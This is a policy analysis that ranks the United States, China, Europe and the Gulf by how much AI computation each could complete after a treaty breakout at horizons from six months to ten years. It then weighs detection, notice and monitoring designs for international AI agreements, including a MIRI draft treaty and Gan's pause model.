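OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

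Both companies chose their own definitions and measured their own progress, and both benefit from appearing to be ahead. Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and both companies have released stronger models since. But the results fit OpenAI's description of an intern, which can carry out a task but still needs someone to decide what is worth doing and whether the answer is right.

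The work that people still do limits how much automation can help. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and the rest takes as long as before, the same people can complete at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as much.

| Share of research work that AI does | Most the same people could complete |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times as much |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 98% | 50 times |

If Anthropic's 26% were a share of working time and applied to every American researcher, it would more than make up for China's lead in published authors, as long as China had no similar automation. The Gulf would need AI to do about 98% of the work to match the research output of America's lead authors, even if the Americans automated nothing. The real gain from automation could be larger than the formula allows, because AI also speeds up work that people still lead, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time.

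If AI could do nearly all of the research, the number of researchers would depend on how many chips a state could spare to run AI researchers. More chips would then provide both more experiments and more researchers, so chips would again be the limiting input at long horizons. The evidence so far falls well short of showing such complete automation.

Over two years, a state should still plan to depend on people. Over five years, it may or may not still depend on them, since Anthropic's measure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months but the remaining work may be much harder to automate. Over ten years, chips seem more likely than AI researchers to be scarce. That would favour the United States, and help the Gulf if it could import enough chips. An embargoed China would have to divide a much smaller stock of chips between automated researchers and their experiments.

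Automation will probably help less with construction, because people still have to install chipmaking tools and connect cables in data centres. A state that no longer needed many AI researchers could still be short of electricians and chip-plant engineers, and it would have to start training them years in advance.

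## How do the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf rank at each horizon?

The United States ranks first at every horizon and the Gulf ranks last. China ranks second in almost every case, but Europe might pass it over five years of open trade, because Europe can import better chips than China can make.

The table ranks the four separately for each trade case, by how much computation each could complete if it alone broke out in January 2027. Each cell gives the rank, the limiting input and the confidence in the rank. For China, open trade means today's export controls continue, so China can rent and smuggle foreign accelerators but can't freely buy the best ones.

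| Actor and trade case | Six months | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, open trade | 1st, installed chips, high | 1st, new chips, high | 1st, electricity, high | 1st, electricity, medium |
| United States, embargo | 1st, installed chips, high | 1st, installed chips, high | 1st, installed chips, high | 1st, chip plants, low |
| China, open trade | 2nd, installed chips, high | 2nd, installed chips, medium | 3rd, chip production, low | 2nd, chip plants, low |
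| China, embargo | 2nd, installed chips, high | 2nd, installed chips, high | 2nd, installed chips, high | 2nd, chip plants, low |
| Europe, open trade | 3rd, installed chips, high | 3rd, electricity, medium | 2nd, electricity, low | 3rd, electricity, low |
| Europe, embargo | 3rd, installed chips, high | 3rd, installed chips, high | 3rd, installed chips, high | 3rd, chip plants, medium |
| Gulf, open trade | 4th, installed chips, high | 4th, chip purchases, medium | 4th, researchers, medium | 4th, chip purchases, low |
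| Gulf, embargo | 4th, installed chips, high | 4th, installed chips, high | 4th, installed chips, high | 4th, installed chips, high |

The ranking treats Europe and the Gulf as single states by assuming that European governments pool their chips and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia pool theirs. This makes both groups look stronger than they are.

### How large are the gaps?

The second table gives the rough totals behind the ranks, in millions of H100e-years. It omits ten-year totals because they would mostly reflect the assumed growth rate.

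| Actor | Open trade, six months | Open trade, two years | Open trade, five years | Embargo, six months | Embargo, two years | Embargo, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 150–190 | 1,300–1,500 | 17 | 66 | 160 |
| China | 3 | 15 | 65 | 2 | 11.5 | 30–50 |
| Europe | 1 | 9–14 | 59–108 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Gulf | Below 0.5 | 3–5 | 23–44 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

The American open-trade figures assume that the chip stock doubles every nine to eleven months until electricity limits it to about 500 million H100e. China's figures include growing Huawei production, 1.2 million H100e rented abroad and another 0.5 million smuggled in each year.

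Europe starts with 1.9 million H100e and the Gulf with 0.4 million. Their ranges run from building half of the new capacity they plan by the end of 2031 to building all of it, which would bring Europe to 21 gigawatts and the Gulf to 8.5. The estimates assume that both add capacity at an even pace, and that hardware uses 1,100 watts per H100e in 2026 and becomes 40% more efficient each year. The five-year embargo figures also account for chips wearing out.

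### The United States

The United States leads at six months because it starts with by far the most chips. At two years, new chips matter more than the original stock, and most of the world's new chips go to the United States. Electricity probably becomes the limit before year five, but by then the United States has completed around twenty times as much computation as China.

An embargo would cut the United States' five-year total by almost nine tenths, a larger share than China would lose. The United States would still have three to five times China's total, because no other state starts with so many chips. If a large share of its foreign researchers also left, that lead might not be enough to produce the better model.

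Over ten years of open trade, China's chip output would have to grow exceptionally fast to catch up with the United States. Even if it reached 9 million H100e a year in 2031 and then grew 1.8-fold every year, China would have about 390 million H100e at the end of 2036, fewer than the United States could power around 2029.

### Does China fall behind and then recover?

China falls further behind the United States in the first few years. Its compute stock is about a seventh of the American one now and would be closer to a twentieth by the end of 2028, when China would have around 8.5 million H100e and the United States 150–200 million.

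The recovery is much weaker. If Chinese memory production expands as expected and American growth runs into the power limit, the ratio improves slightly, to about one in seventeen by the end of 2031. China would stop losing ground but would not regain its present position. A real recovery would have to come between years five and ten, and would depend on new plants making far more chips than any current plan includes.

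China's rank is safest under an embargo because China already makes most of the new chips it gets. It has enough researchers and electricity at every horizon, so it could use extra computing power almost immediately.

### Europe's planned sites

Europe's position after the first year depends on data centres that mostly don't exist yet. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one Amazon site built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

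The European Union's main public programme, AI gigafactories, is a plan to support large computing clusters across the bloc. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. By December it had not issued a formal call for proposals, and it then delayed the call again. By June 2026, more than a year after the programme was announced, construction had not begun at any site. A gigafactory approved in 2027 could open in 2029 or 2030 if it took as long as other large European projects, so the programme adds nothing to a two-year breakout.

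Private projects are further along. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 gigawatts of AI capacity in Europe by 2031, up from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026. France would have 37% of the 2031 total, and Norway and Germany 9% each. The largest sites would be gigawatt-scale projects in France and Portugal, followed by sites above 500 megawatts in six other countries, including Britain, the Netherlands and Romania.

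The forecast's path to 21 gigawatts looks too fast at the start. In the forecast, Europe's share of world capacity rises to 8% in 2028, which would require at least 10 gigawatts, five times its capacity at the end of 2026. Given how long European projects take, most sites that open by the end of 2028 must already have approval, so even the low end of Europe's two-year range in the table may be too high. If Europe added no capacity, it would complete about 4 million H100e-years and would still rank third unless the Gulf finished nearly everything it plans.

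Most of these projects could open within five years. The 19 new gigawatts would cost about $720 billion at the estimated cost per gigawatt of Abu Dhabi's largest site, which a determined group of European governments and foreign investors could pay. If Europe completes somewhat more than half of its plans, it narrowly passes China.

Even if Europe passed China in computation, it might not build the better AI system. Europe has developed far fewer notable models than China, so its researchers would have to learn to run large training projects in the same five years. They could start from Chinese open-weight models, but only those released before the breakout.

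### Stargate UAE and Humain

The Gulf's largest project is the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus's first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI and other American partners. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* put the computing capacity of Stargate UAE at zero. It projected 253,000 H100e from December 2026 and 2.02 million from January 2028.

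These projections rest on a satellite image from November 2025, and most later reports of progress come from people involved in the project. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive at the company building the site said workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment. By October the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The schedule has slipped only slightly, since Epoch AI's current estimate is a few months later than the date in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

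Electricity will be harder to find for the full campus. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that running all 5 gigawatts constantly would take a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now. A solar and battery project due in 2027 should deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock, and a gas plant for data centres should add another, but together they would supply less than half of what the campus needs.

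Saudi Arabia plans more AI computing capacity than it has ordered. Humain, its state-backed AI company, wants 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), and 3 gigawatts by 2030. In October 2026 it expanded its agreement with Nvidia to as much as 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says that 70 of the 84 megawatts should start arriving in mid-2027 but still need final agreements. If these chips are as efficient as those Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi, they would provide about 170,000 H100e.

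Humain and its partner DataVolt are also building 100 megawatts of capacity at Neom, on the Red Sea coast, that should start operating from late 2027. Together, the two projects come to about a tenth of Humain's 2027 target. The company already has some computing power running. The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that a system using AMD chips went into service in August, but doesn't give its size.

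Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Part of the loan will pay for about 25 megawatts of chips, and the rest for substations and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. Saudi Arabia is preparing the power supply well before it has the chips, which would shorten the delay if it later bought them in large numbers.

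### US export licences

The United States decides how many leading chips the Gulf can buy. It first approved exports to G42 in November 2025, and Wccftech reports that the first batch had arrived by May 2026. Epoch AI notes that reported agreements allow G42, Oracle or both to buy about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In return, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

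A US rule of July 2026 made it easier for buyers in the United Arab Emirates to get advanced AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that sales of these chips to the Emirates still require a licence unless the buyer is approved. Approved buyers include Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. Other Emirati companies can apply for approval case by case. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, until about April 2027, and must then become US companies or apply like the others.

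Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* attributes the change to Emirati help in the war, including dozens of airstrikes, and reports that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find it unclear what the United States got in return. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern state has the same status, so Saudi Arabia still needs American licences for its chips.

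The new rule helps an Emirati breakout only while the breakout stays secret, because Washington could withdraw the approvals soon after discovering it. Washington would have even more power over G42 if the company became American. The Emirati government could still seize the chips already in Abu Dhabi, so waiting would help a Gulf state considerably. If Stargate UAE opens on schedule, a breakout in January 2028 would start with about five times as many H100e as one in January 2027.

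### The Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 has slowed the Gulf's plans and made them more expensive, but it hasn't stopped them. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not fully working in September. In April, the Iranian military named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video.

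Reuters' sources say the Emirates now plan to spread most of the 5-gigawatt campus over several sites, some underground, and to add air defences. The first phase is going ahead at its original site, near an air base that hosts American troops. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

Splitting the campus across several sites protects it from a single attack but makes it less useful for a breakout. Every site needs its own power and cooling, and a large training run works best when its chips are close together. The Emirates could still use smaller sites to run many separate experiments or serve customers.

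The war has also raised the cost of building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that insuring $100 million of property in the Gulf against war now costs $5 million, nineteen times as much as before. In their model, an Emirati data centre was worth 3.5% more than an American one before the war, but would be worth 1.7% less after a short war and 7.8% less after a long one. A government that had decided to break out would probably pay the extra cost, so the delay of six months to a year matters more.

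The fighting may not be over. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened data centres across the region, and a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people. Epoch AI thinks a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of AI computing, but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The direct damage would therefore fall mostly on the Gulf, which already ranks last.

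### Could the Gulf overtake Europe?

Under open trade, the best argument for the Gulf is speed. By Carnegie's estimates of construction time, a gigawatt of capacity approved on the first day of a breakout would run for 38 of the first 60 months in the Emirates, 26 in Britain and 18 in Germany. Over those 60 months, the Gulf could therefore match the output of Europe's new sites with roughly half to two thirds as much capacity. A one-year delay from the war would reduce the Emirati figure to 26 months, the same as Britain's.

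Europe's larger plans outweigh this advantage. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of large projects in the Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, together about two fifths of the capacity it forecasts for Europe. Even if the Gulf finished all of its projects by 2031, it would pass Europe within five years only if Europe built about a third of its own or less. The Gulf also has few experienced researchers to use this hardware.

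The Gulf probably doesn't overtake Europe at any of the four horizons. An embargo would leave the Gulf in fourth place but cut its five-year total by more than nine tenths. Europe would lose almost as large a share of its own total.

### If Taiwan stopped supplying chips

Losing Taiwanese supply would push Europe back behind China at the five-year horizon, because China makes its own accelerators and Europe doesn't. The order would be the same as under an embargo, with the United States first, followed by China, Europe and the Gulf.

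Over five years, the United States would complete about three times as much computation as China, compared with around twenty times under open trade. By the end of year five, half of the chips the United States started with would have worn out. Including chips made at home, it would have perhaps 30 million H100e running, while China could have about 25 million.

If the United States had built one large accelerator plant and Chinese output kept growing 1.8-fold a year, China would overtake the United States in completed computation early in the ninth year. More American plants would delay or prevent this. The same calculation applies to an embargo of the United States, so confidence in the country's ten-year rank is low.

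### Published projections for 2030 and 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will have just under 70% of the world's AI capacity in 2031, China about 15%, Europe slightly above 5% and everyone else 11%. In its forecast, the world total grows from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Annual growth slows from 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can't make enough EUV lithography machines.

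The forecast checks this total against chip production. It assumes around 700 EUV machines by 2031, which could make 390–430 gigawatts of AI chips if half their time went to making them. The regional shares are less certain. Europe's comes from a list of announced sites and assumes developers build most of them. China's is based on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. China's starting figure, from Epoch AI, leaves out smuggled chips and is probably somewhat too low.

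Measuring in gigawatts makes China look much stronger relative to Europe. China's 15% would be about 55 gigawatts, which could run only 18–23 million H100e at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site. Europe's 21 gigawatts could run 19 million even with today's Nvidia hardware, and over 50 million if efficiency keeps improving. Europe would at least roughly match China in computing power, so the forecast agrees with the ranking table better than its percentages suggest.

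Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that would raise Europe's share to 15%. Most of the gain would come from the United States, whose share would fall by about 9 percentage points, while China's would fall by 1.5. Europe would then clearly rank second under open trade. But most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 and 2031, even if Europe had committed to it in 2026, so Europe would get little use from it before the five-year horizon.

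The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up the existing and planned clusters in Epoch AI's older survey, leaving out China because there was too little information. Under these plans, the United States would have 54% of the capacity outside China in 2030, the European Union 3% and the rest of the world 43%.

The 43% is almost certainly too high. About two thirds of the rest of the world's total comes from a single jump of 22 million H100e at the end of 2030. That jump is close to TRG Datacenters' inflated figure for the Emirates, so most of it is probably the Abu Dhabi campus. Without it, the American share would be 76% and the European Union's 5%, similar to their shares today.

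The Federal Reserve's totals are also too low to use as a forecast. The American plans come to about 41 million H100e in 2030, only a quarter more than the country already had in November 2026.

Both projections describe ordinary commercial growth. A government that broke out could build faster than its companies now plan to, or it could lose its suppliers and build almost nothing. The projections are therefore most useful if trade stays open and of very little use under an embargo.

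### Which numbers would change a rank?

Three numbers could change the order within plausible ranges.

| Uncertain number | Value used | Change that would alter a rank |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planned new European capacity open by 2031 | Somewhat above half | Below 56%, China stays second over five years of open trade |
| Chinese output in 2030 and 2031 | 9 million H100e a year | At 15 million, Europe would need to finish 69% of its plans to pass China |
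| Yearly growth in Chinese output after 2031 | No single value | At 1.8-fold, China could pass an embargoed United States in year nine |

Europe's second place also depends on better hardware. If the chips it imported became no more efficient after 2026, Europe would get only about 53 million H100e-years over five years even if it finished every planned site, and China would stay ahead. Efficiency would have to improve by a little over 10% a year for Europe to draw level, far less than the recent rate of 40%.

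Other uncertainties are large but don't affect the order. China might have only 3.1 million H100e installed instead of 4.5 million, but that is still more than the highest estimate for Europe. Half the American stock would still be more than twice as large as the other three combined.

The Gulf's rank at two years could change if Humain met its 1.7-gigawatt target on time. Humain's chips would raise the Gulf's two-year total to about 7 million H100e-years, more than Europe's total if Europe built only a quarter of its planned capacity by then. Humain's known orders make this unlikely, but a large new American export licence in early 2027 would be a reason to reconsider.

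## Which horizon should an AI agreement be designed around?

Other governments can stop a breakout only if they detect it and respond before it succeeds. The time they need to do both is the shortest horizon an agreement has to cover. The longest is the agreement's intended life, because a state can spend all those years preparing. Analyses published in 2026 suggest periods as different as four months and three years, mainly because the periods are meant to guard against different dangers.

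### How long would detection and response take?

Suppose inspectors take D months to discover a breach, other governments take R months to stop it, and the state needs B months to build the forbidden system. The agreement can stop that breakout only if D + R is less than B. D is zero in an open breakout, but it could easily be the largest of the three in a secret one.

Because R runs until the response takes effect, an embargo counts as a slow response. Over six months, it would reduce the computation China could complete by only about a third. To counter a breakout that takes months, governments need a response that disables chips already installed, such as sabotage, remote shutdown or a military strike. They could also restart their own AI programmes to stay ahead.

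No agreement limiting frontier AI is in force, so nobody knows how quickly inspectors would find a breach. The most detailed guide is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have to keep every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s at a declared, continuously monitored site.

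The draft requires states to update their register of chips at least every 90 days. A state accused of a breach has five days to explain itself, and must open a suspected site within 24 hours of an order from the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. If a state moved chips just after one update and nobody noticed until the next, inspectors could reach the site a little over three months after the move.

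That estimate leaves out the time the Council takes to decide, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. The Council must also be unanimous, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting any member act alone, with force if necessary, when it has credible evidence of a serious breach.

Small hidden sites would probably take longest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100e, but are unsure about sites of 1,000. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e, running at 40% of its rated speed, would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. It would need four years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4, or about 27 months if its operators cut the computation needed to a third each year and timed the run well. Inspectors could therefore have years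 to find a small site, provided a dangerous system needs far more computation than the legal limit.

Large declared sites leave much less time to detect a breach. Colossus 2 could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in 36 minutes, so only on-site inspectors or instruments could detect the breach in progress.

### Four months' notice

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends letting a state leave an agreement with four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. The four months are a notice period for lawful withdrawal, not an estimate of breakout time.

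The figure comes from imagining a state outside the agreement that was once far behind. It now has enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre. Members want to be free to resume development before this outsider overtakes them, so their notice period shouldn't be longer than the outsider needs to build the data centre. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months, while the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four. Finke uses the shorter time to be safe.

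The outsider would still have to train a model once the building was ready, so with a 90-day training run it would need at least seven months from the start of construction. Four months' notice is also fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

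A short notice period looks much worse to the members that stay, because a departing member already has its chips, buildings and staff and could begin a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired. Scher and colleagues therefore require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment while the other members supervise.

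The right notice period depends on who is outside the agreement. If a serious competitor never joined, members might refuse to sign unless they could withdraw quickly. If every state capable of frontier development joined, the longer period would be safer, and Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. In either case, four months is more useful as a warning of how quickly stockpiled chips can become a working data centre than as a target for breakout time.

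### A target of two to three years

A proposal posted online in September 2026 starts from a target breakout time, as the Iran deal did. It would set the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous level. The proposal counts an AI system as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or can help people carry out biological attacks.

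A horizon of two to three years allows for the possibility that estimates of AI progress are badly wrong. If progress took a third of the expected time, a planned three years would become one, which would still give governments time to react, but a planned one year would become four months. AI also speeds up AI research, so the last stage of developing a dangerous system may take less time than earlier stages, and a model that seems far from dangerous could be only months away from it.

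Such a target would be hard to reach now. The author thought in September that full self-improvement was one to two years away, so governments would have to reverse some existing progress, for example by destroying the weights of GPT-6 and other leading models. That would help only partly, because a state could still start from the best open-weight models.

Governments could instead reduce the number of chips. Suppose again that the forbidden system needs 4 million H100e-years of computation. If each country could use all its chips, the United States (33 million H100e) would finish in about six weeks and China (4.5 million) in about 11 months. For each to need two years, neither could keep more than 2 million H100e. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit would fall to about 1.3 million. The United States would have to give up at least 94% of its chips and China at least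 56%, which would be very hard to negotiate.

Better algorithms would also keep shortening the breakout time after the agreement began. The September proposal would lower the limits in response. Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed falls threefold a year, the size of the clusters that inspectors must watch falls threefold too. If that size started at 16 H100e, inspectors would have to watch single chips after three years. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research into better training methods.

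### Gan's model of a shrinking response time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan asks how long a pause between two rivals can last when either might secretly break it. In his main example, one country is six months ahead, and both stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing.

The follower, the country that is behind, progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

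A simplified version of the model shows why this time shrinks. Let *G* be the capability gap, δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and *a* the follower's monthly progress from its own research. The catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

During the pause, *G* stays the same, but more chips raise *a*. Doubling *a* cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. In the full model, Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year.

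The next part of the model covers whether both countries would keep to the agreement. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1, in unitless values used only for comparison. If the other country catches a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and an open race follows. Cheating is therefore worth less than restraint, on average, once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%.

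Monitoring costs more if it must catch the same share of breakouts in less time. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the assumed cost, spending 1.5 gives a 32% chance of detection only if the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs | Can the agreement continue? |
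|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

After 18.9 months of pause, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though neither has openly broken the agreement and the capability gap hasn't changed.

### How much weight can the 18.9 months bear?

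Gan calls the numbers illustrative. Nobody has measured how much governments value restraint or what monitoring would cost, and how long the agreement could last depends heavily on both. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 31.8, while doubling it means the agreement can't begin. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. If both countries also promised to do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors could verify it, the agreement would become more valuable and could last until month 25.5.

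The model's standard also allows a high risk of failure. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent everything they were willing to spend at the start, they would catch only about 49% of breakouts in time. A government that wanted to catch 90% would find the example agreement too weak from the first day.

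The choice of horizon also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan treats a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. But in the example, even a leader that noticed nothing and waited out the full 36-month pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final result matters, the follower's breakout fails. But passing the leader could be decisive if a few months with the better model are enough to win a war or disable the other country's data centres.

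The leader's threat to restart may also not be credible. Gan reruns the game with the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, where an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. For the first six months, the leader would rather stay paused than join such a race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Once safety research has made a race less dangerous, the threat becomes credible, and the agreement can work from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

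### Slower growth in computing power

Six months is a fast doubling time for computing power. If it doubled every three months instead, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If it doubled every nine months, which is about the recent worldwide rate, the agreement would last until around month 26, according to an approximate recalculation that keeps the initial 12-month catch-up time. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the agreement would not fail for this reason.

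In a pause between the United States and China, China's stock would probably take about two years to double, so by the same calculation it would be more than five years before its catch-up time became too short. But the American stock is growing much faster, and the United States, as the leader, can cheat too.

Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to answer a secret breakout by the leader. In a variant, growing computing power also shortens that time. If the leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4 when computing power doubles every six months, and until about month 17 when it doubles every nine. The country whose computing power grows faster could therefore end the agreement first, even if it is ahead. This is a strong argument for limiting chip production on both sides, because counting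 chips in declared data centres would not stop the growth.

### What inspectors would have to watch

To prevent a breakout within six months, inspectors mainly need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Over longer periods, they also need to know what the state could add. The table compares these needs with the MIRI draft.

| Horizon | What inspectors would have to watch | Does the MIRI draft cover it? |
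|---|---|---|
| Six months | Number, location and use of chips | Yes |
| Two years | Chip and memory production, packaging, shipments | Yes, with an optional limit on yearly output |
| Five years | Chipmaking tools, new plants, power for data centres | Yes for tools and plants, no for power |
| Ten years | Researchers, chip research, power plants | Yes for people and research, no for power |

Counting chips comes first because an unknown stock makes every later estimate unreliable. The highest and lowest estimates of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100e, more than Colossus 2 holds. The draft agreement gives states 120 days to find their chips and move them to declared sites. To find them, governments can use sales records, require owners to report their chips, interview technicians and look for unusual electricity use.

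Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement must cover old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. This is clearly right for the first few years. Over ten years a hidden stockpile matters less, since most chips in regular use would have failed by then, though a state could preserve some by leaving them switched off.

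Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow only slow network cables at some sites. Companies could then keep serving customers, but large training runs would be very difficult. A state would have to replace the cables before a breakout, and inspectors could notice the replacement.

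Production monitoring starts in the chip plant and continues until someone installs the chip at a declared site. It covers high-bandwidth memory, testing and packaging. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips, because chips last only a few years while a plant can supply new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Both the United States and China would therefore have to approve sales of this equipment, and the Council could limit total chip production to prevent a rapid breakout.

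The draft proposes monitoring researchers through interviews, checks on where they work and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Checks on so few people could also help at short horizons, since several well-known researchers leaving their jobs at once might be an early sign of a secret project.

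The draft uses electricity only as evidence of where chips are and how heavily they are used. It doesn't limit power plants or empty data centres, so a state could legally prepare buildings and electricity for millions of chips it didn't yet have. This would save it a year or more after a breakout, but only if it could get the chips. Not limiting electricity is therefore reasonable as long as production monitoring works, but spare power would become much more dangerous if a state could hide a chip plant.

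A stricter treaty could require states to destroy existing chips and close the plants that make them. Scher and colleagues think a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the longest breakout time of any option here. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they expect monitoring to be good enough.

### Will AI advance too fast for long horizons to matter?

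A government that expects superhuman AI within a few years might see no point in monitoring chip plants that will open in 2031. Some forecasts support this view. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete is doubling every four to four and a half months. Gan cites other forecasts by the same group for the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The medians range from 9 to 18 months, much less than it takes to build a chip plant.

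The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) found much longer timelines. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050, which implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The survey set a high standard for AGI, which had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

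The two sets of forecasts don't directly contradict each other. The 9 to 18 months begin only when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while the survey asked for a calendar date. Both are also very uncertain. In the AI Futures forecasts, the 90th percentile for the length of the transition ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

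Without an agreement, new plants and researchers matter if the slower forecasts are right, but they would matter little if the faster ones are, because the race could be over before a new plant opened. An agreement that works slows AI progress, which gives states more time to build. The AI Futures Project's own plan, as Gan summarises it, has the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause from 2035 and resume in 2040. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. A plant begun at the start of any of these periods could supply chips before the period ended.

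Those chips would shorten a later breakout. If China kept adding chips during a pause and had 25 million H100e after five years, it could complete the 4 million H100e-years in the example in about two months instead of 11. The draft treaty allows about three months to reach a suspected site, which would be fast enough at the start but too slow by year five. The problem remains if AI progress is fast, because that shortens the final breakout further.

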